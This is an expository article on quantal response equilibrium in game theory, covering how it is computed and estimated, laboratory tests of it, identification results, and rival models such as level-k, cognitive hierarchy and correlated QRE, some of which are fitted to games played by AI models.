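Gambit, a free software package for game theory, uses this approach. Gambit's *Quantal response equilibria* applies it to Ochs's game with rescaled payoffs. The program computes 193 points along the branch and stops within 0.00002 of the Nash probabilities. It measures its steps by distance along the curve rather than by the change in λ, so it can follow a curve that doubles back, where moving forwards means lowering λ for a while. The stag hunt has a second curve that doubles back, but a program that starts at λ = 0 never finds it because it is separate from the principal branch. This curve starts near the equilibrium in which players hunt the stag a quarter of the time. Along it, λ falls to about 3.6, then rises again as the curve approaches the equilibrium in which nobody hunts the stag.

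Large games are slow to solve. At each point the program must calculate how the expected payoff of every action changes with the probability of every other action, and Bland and Turocy report that computing those payoffs takes most of the running time. In 2016 Turocy put the practical limit for estimation at about 100 strategies in total.

### Estimating λ

McKelvey and Palfrey estimated λ by maximum likelihood, restricted to points on the curve. Since the program already follows the curve, it can look for the best-fitting point along the way with almost no extra computation.

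In the first 16 periods of Ochs's experiment, Row played Top 52.7% of the time and Column played Left 36.6%. Gambit's best fit has λ = 1.85, with Top at 62% and Left at 38%. This λ isn't comparable with those in the tables above because the payoffs are in different units. Ochs paid the two players at different rates, and McKelvey and Palfrey converted the payoffs to 1982 US cents, which multiplied Row's by 0.28 and Column's by 1.11. In the units of the original table, the same fit has a precision of about 0.5 for Row and 2.1 for Column.

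Researchers also estimate λ without solving for the equilibrium, using what Bland and Turocy call the empirical payoff approach. If players are in a QRE, the observed frequencies of actions are good estimates of their opponents' choice probabilities. We can compute each action's expected payoff from these frequencies, treat it as fixed, and estimate λ as if each player were making a decision alone. This gives the same estimate as the full method when the data match a QRE exactly, but the two estimates can differ enormously when they don't.

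In the last four periods of the experiment, Row played Top 45.5% of the time and Column played Left 28.5% of the time. From these frequencies, the full method estimates an infinite λ, meaning Nash equilibrium, and the shortcut estimates zero, meaning purely random choice. At those frequencies, Top was worth 1.14 to Row and Bottom 0.72, while Left was worth 0.55 to Column and Right 0.46. Both players chose the worse action more often, so the shortcut's best fit is λ = 0. The full method instead picks the point on the curve that best predicts the frequencies, which is the Nash end. Neither estimate describes well how carefully the players were choosing.

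Estimates of λ can also be very imprecise. Turocy simulated 100 data sets, each with 50 plays of Ochs's game by logit players with a true λ of 1.5. The full method's estimates averaged 1.50, but they ranged from 0 to 5.2, with a standard deviation of 0.78. The shortcut's estimates averaged 1.35 and were lower than the full method's in 86 of the 100 data sets.

Researchers still fit logit QRE along the principal branch. *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2026), which proposes a new equilibrium concept for games between people and AI systems, fits logit QRE this way as a benchmark. It selects the point on the branch that minimizes the KL divergence from the observed frequencies to the predicted ones, which is equivalent to maximum likelihood.

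### Regular QRE

QRE does not require the logit curve. McKelvey and Palfrey's general version uses a random utility model, with expected payoffs as the utilities. But Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2006) proved in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that if the errors can have any distribution, QRE can fit any pattern of play, which makes it too permissive.

Goeree and colleagues responded by placing conditions on the choice probabilities themselves. They call a QRE regular if every player's response to expected payoffs satisfies four axioms:

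- Interiority: every action has a probability strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: the probabilities vary smoothly with the expected payoffs.
- Responsiveness: if an action's expected payoff rises and the others stay the same, its probability rises.
- Monotonicity: an action with a higher expected payoff has a higher probability.

The logit rule satisfies all four. If payoffs are positive, the rule that makes choice probabilities proportional to dollar payoffs does too. However, no model that adds independent errors to the payoffs can reproduce this second rule.

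In Ochs's game, the axioms alone rule out most behavior. Monotonicity requires Row to play Top more than half the time exactly when L is above 0.2, and Column to play Left more than half the time exactly when T is below 0.5. The earlier argument about Row's play used only these two conditions, so T must exceed 0.5 in every regular QRE, and L must therefore lie between 0.2 and 0.5. These bounds form a rectangle that covers 15% of the square of possible probabilities, and the own-payoff effect holds throughout it. A researcher can therefore test the direction of the effect without assuming the logit curve or estimating λ.

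Friedman and Mauersberger narrow the predictions further by assuming that all players share the same response curve and that only payoff differences matter. The player with more at stake must then have choice probabilities further from 50–50. In this game, that condition removes nearly half of the rectangle. The remaining regions meet where both players have the same amount at stake, which happens when Top has probability 5/7 and Left has probability 2/7. This point is an exact logit QRE at λ = 2.14, and one of the few we can write down without a computer.

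### Games played in stages

People often make several choices in one game and see some of the other players' moves in between. *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1998) treats each decision as if a separate agent of the player made it, instead of treating a complete plan for the whole game as a single action and applying QRE to the plans. Each agent responds noisily to the payoffs expected from that point on, taking into account that everyone who moves later, including the player's own later agents, will also respond noisily. This is called agent quantal response equilibrium, and Gambit uses it by default for games entered as a tree of moves.

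Predictions then depend on how the game divides a choice into steps. Suppose a person picks among three equally good options, A, B and C. If they choose once, the logit rule gives A a probability of one third. If they first decide whether to take A, and choose between B and C only if they decline it, the probability is one half. McKelvey and Palfrey found that agent QRE matched some experiments in which people played strategically equivalent games differently, although traditional game theory often treats the way choices are divided as irrelevant.

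Their best-known example is the centipede game, from an experiment they had published in 1992. Two players take turns. The first can either take $0.40 and leave $0.10 for the other, or pass. Each pass doubles both amounts and gives the other player the choice. If nobody has taken after four moves, the first player gets $6.40 and the second $1.60.

If both players are selfish and make no errors, the game ends at the first move. At the last move, the second player would take $3.20 instead of passing for $1.60. Expecting that, the first player would take $1.60 at the third move, so the second would take $0.80 at the second move, and the first should take $0.40 immediately. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, note that the first player takes immediately in every Nash equilibrium of the game. But in experiments, fewer than 10% of first players do so.

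Agent QRE can also be solved backwards, without searching for a fixed point, because each move depends only on later ones. With McKelvey and Palfrey's estimate of λ = 1.70 per dollar, the second player takes at the last move with probability σ(1.70 × 1.60) = 0.94. Passing at the third move is therefore worth 0.94 × $0.80 + 0.06 × $6.40 = $1.15 to the first player. Taking is worth $1.60, so the first player takes with probability σ(1.70 × 0.45) = 0.68. Repeating the calculation for the earlier moves fills in the table. The observed rates come from McKelvey and Palfrey (2015), *Erratum to: Quantal response equilibria for extensive form games*.

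| Move | Worth of taking | Worth of passing | Predicted to take | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (first player) | $0.40 | $1.06 | 25% | 7% |
| 2 (second player) | $0.80 | $1.25 | 32% | 38% |
| 3 (first player) | $1.60 | $1.15 | 68% | 64% |
| 4 (second player) | $3.20 | $1.60 | 94% | 75% |

In the first two rows, passing is now worth more than taking. A small chance of a mistake at the last move makes passing at the third move a little less bad and therefore more likely, which in turn makes passing more attractive at the first two moves. So early passing is usually the better choice, and people who take at once are making a mistake. McKelvey and Palfrey originally explained the passing by assuming that some players were altruists, but agent QRE accounts for much of it with selfish players.

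But the model overstates how often people take at the first move, especially in the six-move version, where it predicts 24% and the observed rate was under 1%. The best-fitting λ for six moves is 0.61, far below the range of 1.54 to 1.87 around the four-move estimate, so a λ estimated from the four-move game would not have predicted play in the six-move game very well.

As λ grows, the logit version approaches a sequential equilibrium, a stricter form of Nash equilibrium in which players' plans must make sense at every point of the game, even points they don't expect to reach. For all but exceptional payoffs, it selects exactly one sequential equilibrium. Computing that equilibrium can be hard. *A Characterization of Sequential Equilibrium through ε-Perfect γ-Sequential Equilibrium* (2025) compared methods on several games and found that Gambit's method had difficulty converging accurately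 to the unique sequential equilibrium.

### What correct beliefs demand

QRE relaxes the Nash equilibrium assumption that players respond perfectly to their beliefs, but it keeps the assumption that their beliefs about others' behavior are exactly right. In Ochs's game at λ = 1, Row correctly expects Column to play Left 39% of the time and plays Top 72% of the time. If Row expected Column to play Left 20% of the time, as in the Nash equilibrium, Top and Bottom would look equally good, and Row would play Top 50% of the time. If Row expected Column to choose at random, Row would play Top 82% of the time. The predictions are thus quite sensitive to beliefs, even with the precision fixed.

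Reaching the right belief by reasoning alone would be very difficult. Row would need to know Column's payoffs and precision, as well as what Column expects of Row, and would in effect have to solve equations that economists solve with software. It seems odd that someone who could do this would then choose the worse action 28% of the time. In the centipede game, the first player must also foresee their own mistakes, because the value of passing at the first move depends partly on the 32% chance that they will pass again at the third, when taking would be better.

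Experience is a more plausible route to correct beliefs. Someone who has played many rounds against different opponents only has to notice that they choose Left about 39% of the time, without knowing why. Goeree and colleagues (2018) describe equilibrium as a state with no further opportunity for learning, because the choices match the beliefs behind them. QRE is therefore a more natural description of experienced players than of people facing a game for the first time. Models that don't assume correct beliefs, such as level-k reasoning, may be a better starting point for new players.

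The demand also looks less strange if the noise comes from private tastes. Goeree and colleagues point out that a QRE with random errors is also an ordinary equilibrium of a game with private information, in which each player knows their own momentary preferences but only the distribution of everyone else's. In that game nobody makes a mistake, and Row may play Bottom because they like it better at that moment. Row still has to know how often Column's tastes will favour Left.

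## Laboratory tests of quantal response equilibrium

QRE became popular with experimenters because it explains departures from Nash equilibrium that many of them had already seen. When McKelvey and Palfrey introduced it, they fitted it to data from experiments that other researchers had run. One was a card game that Barry O'Neill designed in 1987. Two players each pick an ace, a two, a three or a joker. The first player wins if both pick the joker, or if they pick different cards and neither is a joker. Otherwise the second player wins. In the Nash equilibrium, each player picks the joker 40% of the time. In O'Neill's experiment, the first players picked it about 36% of the time and the second players about 43%.

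A logit QRE with λ = 12 per win gives the same two percentages. Noise pulls the probability of choosing each card towards 25%, so the first player picks the joker less than 40% of the time. This makes the joker a better choice for the second player, who wins with it whenever the first player picks another card. QRE fit Ochs's game less closely, since the best-fitting QRE overstated how often Row played Top.

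Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, found much larger departures in games that people played only once. In their matching pennies game, Column gets 40 cents when the choices match and 80 cents when they don't. Row gets 40 cents when the choices don't match and 80 cents for Bottom–Right. Goeree and Holt varied only Row's prize for Top–Left.

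| Row's prize for Top–Left | Top, Nash | Top, observed | Left, Nash | Left, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 cents | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| 320 cents | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |
| 44 cents | 50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |

The Nash equilibrium predicts play well in the first version but predicts Row's choices very badly in the other two. Row's choices follow Row's own prize, which is the own-payoff effect that every regular QRE predicts. But the simplest logit QRE, with one λ for both players, underestimates the effect in the 320-cent version. Whatever the value of λ, it predicts that Row plays Top at most about 85% of the time, compared with the observed 96%.

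Their other well-known example is the traveler's dilemma. Two travelers each claim between $1.80 and $3.00 in compensation for a lost item. The airline pays both of them the lower claim, then transfers a fixed penalty from the person who claimed more to the person who claimed less. Claiming a cent less than the other person earns more than matching their claim whenever the penalty is more than a cent, so in the only Nash equilibrium both claim $1.80. About 80% of people claimed $1.80 when the penalty was $1.80, but about 80% claimed the full $3.00 when it was 5 cents.

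Noise explains why the penalty matters. Against someone who claims at random, the best claim is about $2.90 when the penalty is 5 cents and $1.80 when it is $1.80. When the penalty is small, a little randomness in the other person's claim therefore makes high claims sensible, and these encourage other high claims. In 1999 Monica Capra and colleagues fitted data from several penalty levels with a single error distribution. As Haile and colleagues note, most researchers who fit logit QRE estimate a new λ for each treatment, which makes a good fit much easier to get.

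### QRE with unrestricted errors

Haile and colleagues asked how much we learn when QRE fits the data from one game. Sometimes we learn very little, even with logit errors. In one game that McKelvey and Palfrey refitted, each player has three actions, one of which is dangerous if the opponent makes a certain mistake. Above a threshold value of λ, the logit QRE gives that action almost no probability. Varying λ can then produce nearly any split between the other two actions, provided that the Nash action gets at least half. If people avoid the dangerous action, as we might expect anyway, the researcher has one free parameter to fit one remaining number, the split between the other two actions.

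Their more general theorem shows that QRE with unrestricted errors can fit any choice probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 in any single game with finitely many actions. This holds even if each action's errors must average zero and be independent of the other actions' errors.

The proof is short for two actions. Suppose that, given how the opponents actually play, B earns a player $1 more than A on average, but the player picks A 90% of the time. Let B have no error, and let A's error be +$2 with probability 0.9 and −$18 with probability 0.1. This error averages zero, and adding it makes A look better than B exactly 90% of the time. In general, if the payoff gap is h and the observed share of the worse action is p, its error can be

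- α with probability p, for some α greater than h
- −αp/(1 − p) with probability 1 − p.

The same method works for every player. Each player then responds to the others' observed play with exactly the observed probabilities, so the observed play is by definition a QRE.

A second construction gives the two actions' errors the same distribution but makes them dependent. B's error is spread evenly from −10 to 10, and A's error is B's error plus 2. Results above 10 wrap round to the bottom of the range, so 11 becomes −9. Each error taken alone is then spread evenly over the same range. A's error is 2 higher than B's nine times out of ten and 18 lower otherwise, so the player again picks A 90% of the time.

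Logit QRE is still falsifiable. For a given game, logit QREs lie on one or more curves, and most possible choice probabilities are far from them. Errors that are independent and identically distributed also rule out the 90% example, because they always make the better action more likely. The theorem shows that the predictions come from the assumptions about errors. If logit QRE fails a test, the logistic curve may be wrong, and the general idea of noisy equilibrium may still be right.

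### Restrictions that make QRE testable

Regular QRE was one reply, and it requires that players choose better actions more often. Haile and colleagues accept that researchers can check this monotonicity condition within a single game, but note that the condition can fail for reasonable-looking errors, such as errors shared by similar actions.

In 2019, Goeree, Holt and three co-authors proposed rank-dependent choice equilibrium, in which players have correct beliefs and choose actions with higher expected payoffs at least as often as those with lower ones. The model has no response curve to estimate, and it predicts a region of choice probabilities instead of a point. M equilibrium, which Goeree and Philippos Louis published in 2021, allows beliefs to be wrong as long as they imply the same ranking of actions as the true expected payoffs. In Ochs's game, Top is better for Row whenever Column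 plays Left more than 20% of the time. If the true figure is 39%, M equilibrium allows Row to believe it is 30%, but not 15%. These models are harder to reject than logit QRE, so passing a test is weaker evidence for them, especially when the predicted region is large.

Researchers can also compare behavior across games. This requires an assumption called invariance, that a player's errors keep the same distribution when the payoffs change. Without it, we could choose a new error distribution for each game, and the theorem would apply again. Haile and colleagues derived a test that ranks a player's actions by how much their expected payoffs rose from one game to another. Under invariance, the probability of the action that gained most can't fall, nor can the combined probability of the top two, the top three and so on.

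They also suggested removing actions. In a random utility model with fixed errors, this can't make the remaining actions less popular. In a game, though, removing one player's action usually changes what the opponents do, and therefore the payoffs of the remaining actions. An experimenter can avoid this by pairing the player with an opponent whose payoffs don't depend on what the player does.

### Larger payoffs

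If λ is a stable trait of the players, multiplying every payoff by four should have the same effect as multiplying λ by four. McKelvey, Palfrey and Roberto Weber tested such predictions in 2000, using two-by-two games with payoffs of different sizes, and found little support for them. Haile and colleagues add that logit QRE failed to fit those data when both players had the same λ, which led the three to let λ differ between players.

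Other experiments also count against a fixed error distribution. Haile and colleagues cite a study of auctions that formally rejected one, and work by Camerer, Ho and Chong in which a fixed distribution predicted poorly across games. Perhaps people's errors grow with the payoffs, so that λ falls as the stakes rise. Regular QRE could accommodate that, since it doesn't require the same response curve in every game. But a λ estimated at one level of stakes would then predict behavior poorly at another.

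### Testing without the logit curve

Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2021), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, tested QRE across games without assuming a particular error distribution. They used a condition called cyclic monotonicity, which QRE implies if the error distribution is the same in every game. For two games, each action's change in expected payoff is multiplied by its change in choice probability, and the sum of these products can't be negative, because choices must on the whole move towards the actions that have improved. Longer chains of games give similar conditions.

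Ninety-six students at the University of California, Irvine, played four games in which each player picks 1, 2 or J. In the basic game, Row wins if both pick J or if one picks 1 and the other picks 2. Otherwise Column wins. The winner gets 30 points and the loser gets 10. A variant raises Row's payoff from 10 to 20 when both pick 1 and changes nothing else. The expected payoffs below are based on how often the Column players actually chose each option.

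| Row's option | Expected payoff, basic game | Expected payoff, variant | Share, basic game | Share, variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.2 | 17.8 | 27% | 47% |
| 2 | 16.5 | 19.7 | 35% | 22% |
| J | 17.3 | 17.3 | 38% | 31% |

Option 2 improved the most, yet far fewer Row players chose it. The total for this pair of games is about −0.09, which violates the condition. Row players probably moved towards option 1 because they saw the higher payoff next to it. They did not allow for the Column players also moving towards 1 (from 33% to 49%), which made 2 the best reply. The own-payoff effect is one of QRE's successes, but here it was stronger than QRE can explain.

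Melo and colleagues rejected QRE in the pooled data, with a test statistic of 68 against a critical value of 30. All the evidence against it came from choices in the Row role. When they tested each student separately, using the student's own play in the other role as a stand-in for their beliefs, they rejected QRE for only 29 of the 96 at the 5% level. If students differ in their errors, pooling them could cause a false rejection. But the individual tests had much less data, so their failure to reject QRE is weak evidence for it. Each student played a game for only 10 or 20 rounds, switching roles partway, and most played only two of the four games. The tests also assumed that students cared only about their expected winnings.

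### Freeing utility and errors

Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie (2024), in *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, collected far more choices per person, which let them relax the assumption about money as well. In their experiment, 100 students in Vienna each played 200 matching pennies games, with one prize for each player varying between €10 and €48. The researchers estimated flexible curves for the utility of money and the distribution of errors, then tested whether the same curves described choices both in games with mid-range prizes and in the rest. As in Melo and colleagues' test, the distribution of errors had to be the same across games.

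The individual tests checked whether each participant responded noisily to the other side's actual choice frequencies. With utility assumed to equal money and errors assumed to be logistic, the tests rejected this hypothesis for 70% of participants. Relaxing either assumption alone lowered the figure to about 50%, and relaxing both lowered it to 30%. Some of the remaining rejections are probably false alarms, because in simulations with 200 choices the test rejected true quantal responders somewhat more often than it should have. The simulations also showed that the flexible test can detect people who don't respond to their opponents' real behavior, so a loss of power doesn't fully explain the drop in rejections.

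The estimated errors did not have the logit shape. Very small and very large errors were more common than in a logistic distribution with the same variance, and moderate errors were less common. This estimate is for the whole group, so a mixture of people with different precisions could produce this pattern even if each person followed the logit rule.

The errors did not average zero either. Participants acted as though the option at the top of the screen was worth about €3 (about 6% of the largest prize) more than it was. A logit rule with a default can represent this bias by giving the top option a larger default probability. A higher λ wouldn't represent it properly, because it shrinks random mistakes in both directions, and this mistake always favours the top option.

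When Hoelzemann and colleagues pooled all participants, they rejected QRE under every specification, including the most flexible. But QRE with flexible errors achieved more than 90% of the possible improvement over random guessing, with the maximum set by a flexible statistical description of the choices. It also predicted the choices of participants left out of the fitting better than logit QRE did. With 20,000 choices, a test can detect even small departures from a model, so QRE can predict these choices well even if it doesn't describe them exactly.

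### Measuring beliefs

Choice data alone don't show whether QRE fails because people responded badly to their beliefs or because their beliefs were wrong. Friedman and Ward (2019), in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, separated the two by asking participants what they expected their opponents to do. Participants played another version of matching pennies, in which player 1's prize X took six values. They played each game several times, in random order, without learning the results along the way.

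In every game, both players chose an action more often when they thought it had become more valuable, as QRE requires. Monotonicity failed only for player 1, who in each game chose the worse action more than half the time over a range of stated beliefs. The payoffs were chances of winning a fixed prize, so ordinary risk aversion can't explain this. Friedman and Ward attribute it to diminishing returns, meaning that an extra percentage point matters less to someone whose chance of winning is already high.

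The two players' beliefs were wrong in different ways. Player 1's beliefs were slightly too close to 50–50. Player 2 expected player 1 to overwhelmingly choose an action when its prize was large and avoid it when its prize was small, but player 1s actually stayed fairly close to an even split. Friedman and Ward attribute the difference to player 1 thinking harder about what player 2 will expect when facing the unusual prize.

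They also calculated the choices players would have made with only one kind of imperfection. Assuming errorless responses to the stated beliefs gave predictions closer to player 2's actual choices, while assuming noisy responses to correct beliefs gave predictions closer to player 1's. Neither set of predictions was very accurate. QRE allows noisy responses but not mistaken beliefs, which are important here, at least for players who get no feedback.

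### Twelve games and several rivals

Because QRE has an extra parameter, outperforming Nash equilibrium is a weak test of it. In 2008, Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura compared QRE with three other alternatives to Nash equilibrium, using twelve two-by-two games. Each of 108 groups of eight people played one game for 200 periods with random rematching. In two of the rival models, players look at a small sample of past experience and choose whatever would have done best. In the third, impulse balance equilibrium, players are drawn towards the action that would have done better last time, and play settles where the pulls in the two directions are equal. Selten and Chmura ranked impulse balance first, the two sampling models next, then QRE, and Nash equilibrium last.

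Christoph Brunner, Colin Camerer and Jacob Goeree reanalysed the data in 2011 and found errors in the calculations. After they corrected these, Nash equilibrium was still clearly the worst, but the other four models did about equally well. They also pointed out that impulse balance equilibrium builds in loss aversion by giving extra weight to losses. In data from other experiments, the rival models outperformed it once they included loss aversion too. QRE therefore no longer ranked low, but these games gave no reason to prefer it to the other three models.

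*Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* compared logit QRE with a new model on the same twelve games in October 2026. Logit QRE treats the players' choices as independent, given each player's probabilities. The new model builds on correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator draws a pair of actions and privately tells each player their own action, and neither player can gain by disobeying. Correlated QRE allows some gain from disobeying, up to a limit called a slack. Among the joint distributions that respect the slacks, it selects the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one closest to uniform. The full version has a separate slack for each action of each player.

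| Model | Fitted parameters per game | Mean KL divergence from human play |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0 | 0.0847 |
| Logit QRE | 1 | 0.0093 |
| Correlated QRE, one slack | 1 | 0.0072 |
| Correlated QRE, one slack per player | 2 | 0.0057 |
| Correlated QRE, one slack per action | 4 | 0.0040 |

For scale, predicting that a coin will land heads half the time gives a divergence of 0.0093 if it actually lands heads about 57% of the time, and 0.0040 if it lands heads 54.5% of the time. The divergence for Nash equilibrium is what the same prediction would give if the coin landed heads about 70% of the time. Most of the improvement therefore comes from moving from Nash equilibrium to logit QRE.

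The comparison between 0.0040 and 0.0093 is rather lopsided because the model with four slacks has only three numbers to fit in each two-by-two game, since the probabilities of the four outcomes add up to one. The entropy rule stops the model from matching every pattern, but it still has a lot of freedom, and the paper measures fit on the same data used to choose the slacks. The version with one slack is a fairer comparison, and it still has a lower average than logit QRE. It did better in six of the twelve games, worse in five, and tied to the reported precision in the other.

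The correlation would also be hard to interpret. The players had no mediator or shared signal, and they met new opponents at random within their group. Combining data from groups and periods in which people played differently can itself produce some correlation.

Logit QRE fitted better than even the four-slack version of correlated QRE in three of the twelve games, though the difference clearly exceeded sampling error in only one (0.0002 against 0.0261). It also did better on hypothetical matches between people and AI models, with an average divergence of 0.089 against 0.100. *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* constructed these matches by multiplying human choice frequencies by those of six OpenAI models, so the choices were independent by design, as logit QRE assumes. For pairs of AI models playing the same games, correlated QRE had a small advantage, 0.235 against 0.243, but both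 versions of QRE fitted far worse than they did for people.

In larger games between AI models, with three to seven actions per player, correlated QRE fitted better in 111 of 147 pairings and logit QRE in 24, while neither fitted clearly better in the other 12. In some of the 24 pairings, the AI models almost always chose the same actions. Logit QRE can reproduce this with a high λ, but correlated QRE's entropy rule still spreads probability over actions that neither player chose.

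## Noisy response combined with limited strategic reasoning

Several models keep QRE's noisy responses but allow for mistaken beliefs like those Friedman and Ward measured. These models assume that people reason only to a limited extent about the other player, and researchers use them mainly for games people are playing for the first time.

In level-k reasoning, a level-0 player doesn't think about the opponent, and most researchers assume that they pick at random. A level-1 player expects to meet a level-0 player and chooses the best response. A level-2 player expects a level-1 player, and so on. Researchers estimate how many people are at each level and usually allow for some errors. In a common version, someone who makes an error is equally likely to pick any wrong action, so a mistake that greatly reduces their payoff is as likely as one that barely reduces it.

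Camerer, Ho and Chong's 2004 cognitive hierarchy model gives players a more realistic picture of the population. A level-2 player expects a mixture of level-0 and level-1 players, in their true proportions. The levels usually follow a Poisson distribution, so the average level τ determines all the shares. With τ = 1.12, for example, 33% of people are at level 0, 37% at level 1, 20% at level 2 and 10% at higher levels. A level-2 player ignores everyone at level 2 or above, and therefore expects 47% of opponents to be at level 0 and 53% at level 1. Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland point out that in both models players believe that others reason to a strictly lower level than they do. In the original cognitive hierarchy model, players above level 0 make no errors.

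Quantal level-k, which Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson proposed in 1994, adds logit responses to levels 1 and 2. Each level has its own precision, and level-2 players can be wrong about the precision of level-1 players. The model has five parameters: the two precisions, level-2 players' belief about level-1 players' precision, and the shares of level-1 and level-2 players.

Goeree and Holt's 2004 model of noisy introspection uses a steady loss of precision instead of separate levels. Each player considers what the opponent will do, what the opponent expects them to do, and so on, and the precision λ falls by a constant factor at each step. If λ is 1 for the player's own choice and the factor is 2, it is 0.5 for the opponent's imagined choice and 0.25 for the choice the player imagines the opponent expecting. After a few more steps the responses are practically random, so we can start there and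 work back to the player's own choice.

### The game with prizes of 4 and 1

In Ochs's game, Row's advantage from Top is 5L − 1 and Column's advantage from Left is 1 − 2T, where L and T are the probabilities of Left and Top. A level-1 Row player expects Left half the time and, with λ = 1, plays Top with probability σ(1.5) = 0.82. A level-1 Column player expects Top half the time, which makes Left and Right equally good, and so plays each half the time.

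A level-2 Row player faces a level-1 Column player who still plays Left half the time, so the probability of Top stays at 0.82. A level-2 Column player expects Top 82% of the time and plays Left with probability σ(1 − 1.64) = 0.35.

| Model, with λ = 1 | Top | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Level 1 | 82% | 50% |
| Level 2 | 82% | 35% |
| Level 3 | 68% | 35% |
| Level 2 with cognitive hierarchy beliefs (τ = 1.12) | 82% | 42% |
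| Cognitive hierarchy, all levels together | 71% | 47% |
| Noisy introspection, precision halved at each step | 80% | 41% |
| QRE | 72% | 39% |

As k rises, the choice probabilities of level-k players gradually approach the QRE at λ = 1 but never converge at λ = 2, for the same reason that repeated guessing fails there. QRE therefore isn't just level-k with a very high k.

Limited reasoning can produce a larger own-payoff effect than QRE. In Goeree and Holt's matching pennies game with a 320-cent prize, Row players chose Top 96% of the time, more than logit QRE allows at any λ. In a QRE, Row foresees that Column will avoid Left, which makes Top less attractive. A level-2 Row player expects Left half the time, so Top has an expected payoff of 180 cents and Bottom 60. If all players are level 2 and λ is 2.65 per dollar, Row plays Top 96% of the time, matching the data, but Column plays Left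 27% of the time, well above the observed 16%.

Limited strategic reasoning can also explain why Row players in Melo and colleagues' experiment moved towards option 1 when one of its payoffs rose. A level-1 player, who assumes the opponent plays randomly, would do the same because the change raises option 1's expected payoff but not those of the other two options.

### Predicting play in new games

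The cognitive hierarchy population and the QRE differ by only one percentage point for Row in Ochs's game, so it takes many games to tell such models apart. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2017), in *Predicting human behavior in unrepeated, simultaneous-move games*, compared QRE with the other four models on ten published datasets, which together contain 142 two-player games and 13,863 choices. They divided the games into ten parts, estimated each model's parameters on nine of them, and scored the model by the probability it gave to the choices in the tenth. They did this for every part in each of ten random divisions. They kept all the choices from a game in the same part, so a model couldn't score well by learning how people had played that particular game.

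Within a dataset, the models ranked in the same order on the training games as on new test games only 45% of the time.

In 82% of the games, people chose actions that no Nash equilibrium uses, so the Nash prediction alone would give the data a probability of zero. Wright and Leyton-Brown therefore mixed the Nash prediction with random choice so that they could score it, and the best-fitting mixture was well over half random.

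QRE and noisy introspection predicted better than level-k and cognitive hierarchy on five datasets and worse on five others, counting the pooled data as a dataset. If people respond noisily and their reasoning is limited, a model that includes only one of these features should predict well in some games and badly in others. Quantal level-k includes both, and it predicted best on the pooled data and on most of the separate datasets.

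But its estimated parameters were strange. It put 32% of people at level 0, though many researchers assume there are almost none. The precision of level-1 players was 0.16 for each cent of payoff, but level-2 players believed it was 0.05. These values imply that when one action is worth 10 cents more than another, level-1 players choose it 83% of the time, while level-2 players expect them to choose it only 62% of the time.

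People may really underestimate each other this much, or the low figure may reflect a belief that some opponents are at level 0. A mixture of level-0 and level-1 players in the estimated shares would choose the better action 69% of the time, much closer to what level-2 players expect. Cognitive hierarchy models include this mixture directly.

Wright and Leyton-Brown compared 29 versions of the model and recommended a two-parameter version called Poisson-QCH (quantal cognitive hierarchy). All players above level 0 have the same λ and know that they do, and their beliefs about lower levels follow the cognitive hierarchy rule. This version predicted the pooled data slightly better than the original five-parameter model. With payoffs in cents, the estimates were λ = 0.20 and τ = 1.12, so a level-1 player choosing between two actions picks the one worth 10 cents more 88% of the time. Some more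 flexible versions scored higher on average, but their performance varied much more across sets of test games.

Wright and Leyton-Brown believe that people reason in steps like these. They are less sure whether logit noise describes how people think or is only a better approximation than errors whose probability doesn't depend on the payoff lost.

### Who is at level 0?

Even the two-parameter model puts a third of people at level 0, where it assumes they choose at random. It is hard to believe that so many people do this or that others expect it. In *Level-0 Models for Predicting Human Behavior in Games*, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2019) give the example of an action that always pays everyone very little, which random players would choose as often as any other. They instead let level-0 players follow simple rules, such as choosing the action with the largest possible payoff or the largest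 possible total for both players. This improved the predictions of every level-based model they tried.

d'Eon, Murad and colleagues (2026), in *ElementaryNet*, replaced the hand-written rules with a neural network and used a larger collection of 26,553 choices in 366 games. An earlier network called GameNet had predicted best when all its players were at level 0, which seemed to suggest that people don't reason about their opponents. d'Eon and colleagues proved that GameNet's level-0 part could itself work out a response to the opponent's likely action. Their own network can't do this, because it first reduces the two players' payoffs in each outcome to a single number. With strategic levels added on top, it predicted as well as GameNet. Without them, it did worse than the simple model in which level-0 players choose at random. So at least some of these people seem to have reasoned about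 their opponents.

With the network, the estimated share of level-0 players rose from 33% to over 70%. Part of this increase may be relabelling, because a level-1 player in the older model picks the action with the highest average payoff. That requires no thought about what the opponent wants, so the same person could be classed as level 0 with the network. Levels 0 and 1 together already made up about 70% of people in the older model. But the network predicted much worse when its input included only the player's own payoffs, so people's simple rules probably also take the other player's payoffs into account.

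### Completeness

A model's prediction error is hard to judge without knowing how much error is avoidable. Economists use a score called completeness, which *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) applied to first-time play in 486 games with three actions per player:

completeness = (error of random guessing − error of the model) / (error of random guessing − error of the best available predictor)

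A score of 0% means that the model does no better than guessing, and 100% means that it matches the best predictor.

By this measure, noise can matter more than deeper reasoning. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) reports that on first-time play, cognitive hierarchy has a completeness of 44% without logit noise and 73% with it. Level-1 reasoning with logit noise also reaches 73%. Cognitive hierarchy with logit noise is more flexible than logit level-1, meaning it can fit more kinds of made-up data, so its nearly identical score is less impressive. The simpler logit level-1 model seems the better choice for first-time play.

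Fudenberg and Liang (2018), in *Predicting and Understanding Initial Play*, found that the level-1 action was the most common choice in 72% of 86 laboratory games and 87% of 200 games with random payoffs. In nine of the laboratory games where it was not, people preferred an action with nearly the same average payoff but less variation in payoffs. Allowing for risk aversion improved the predictions.

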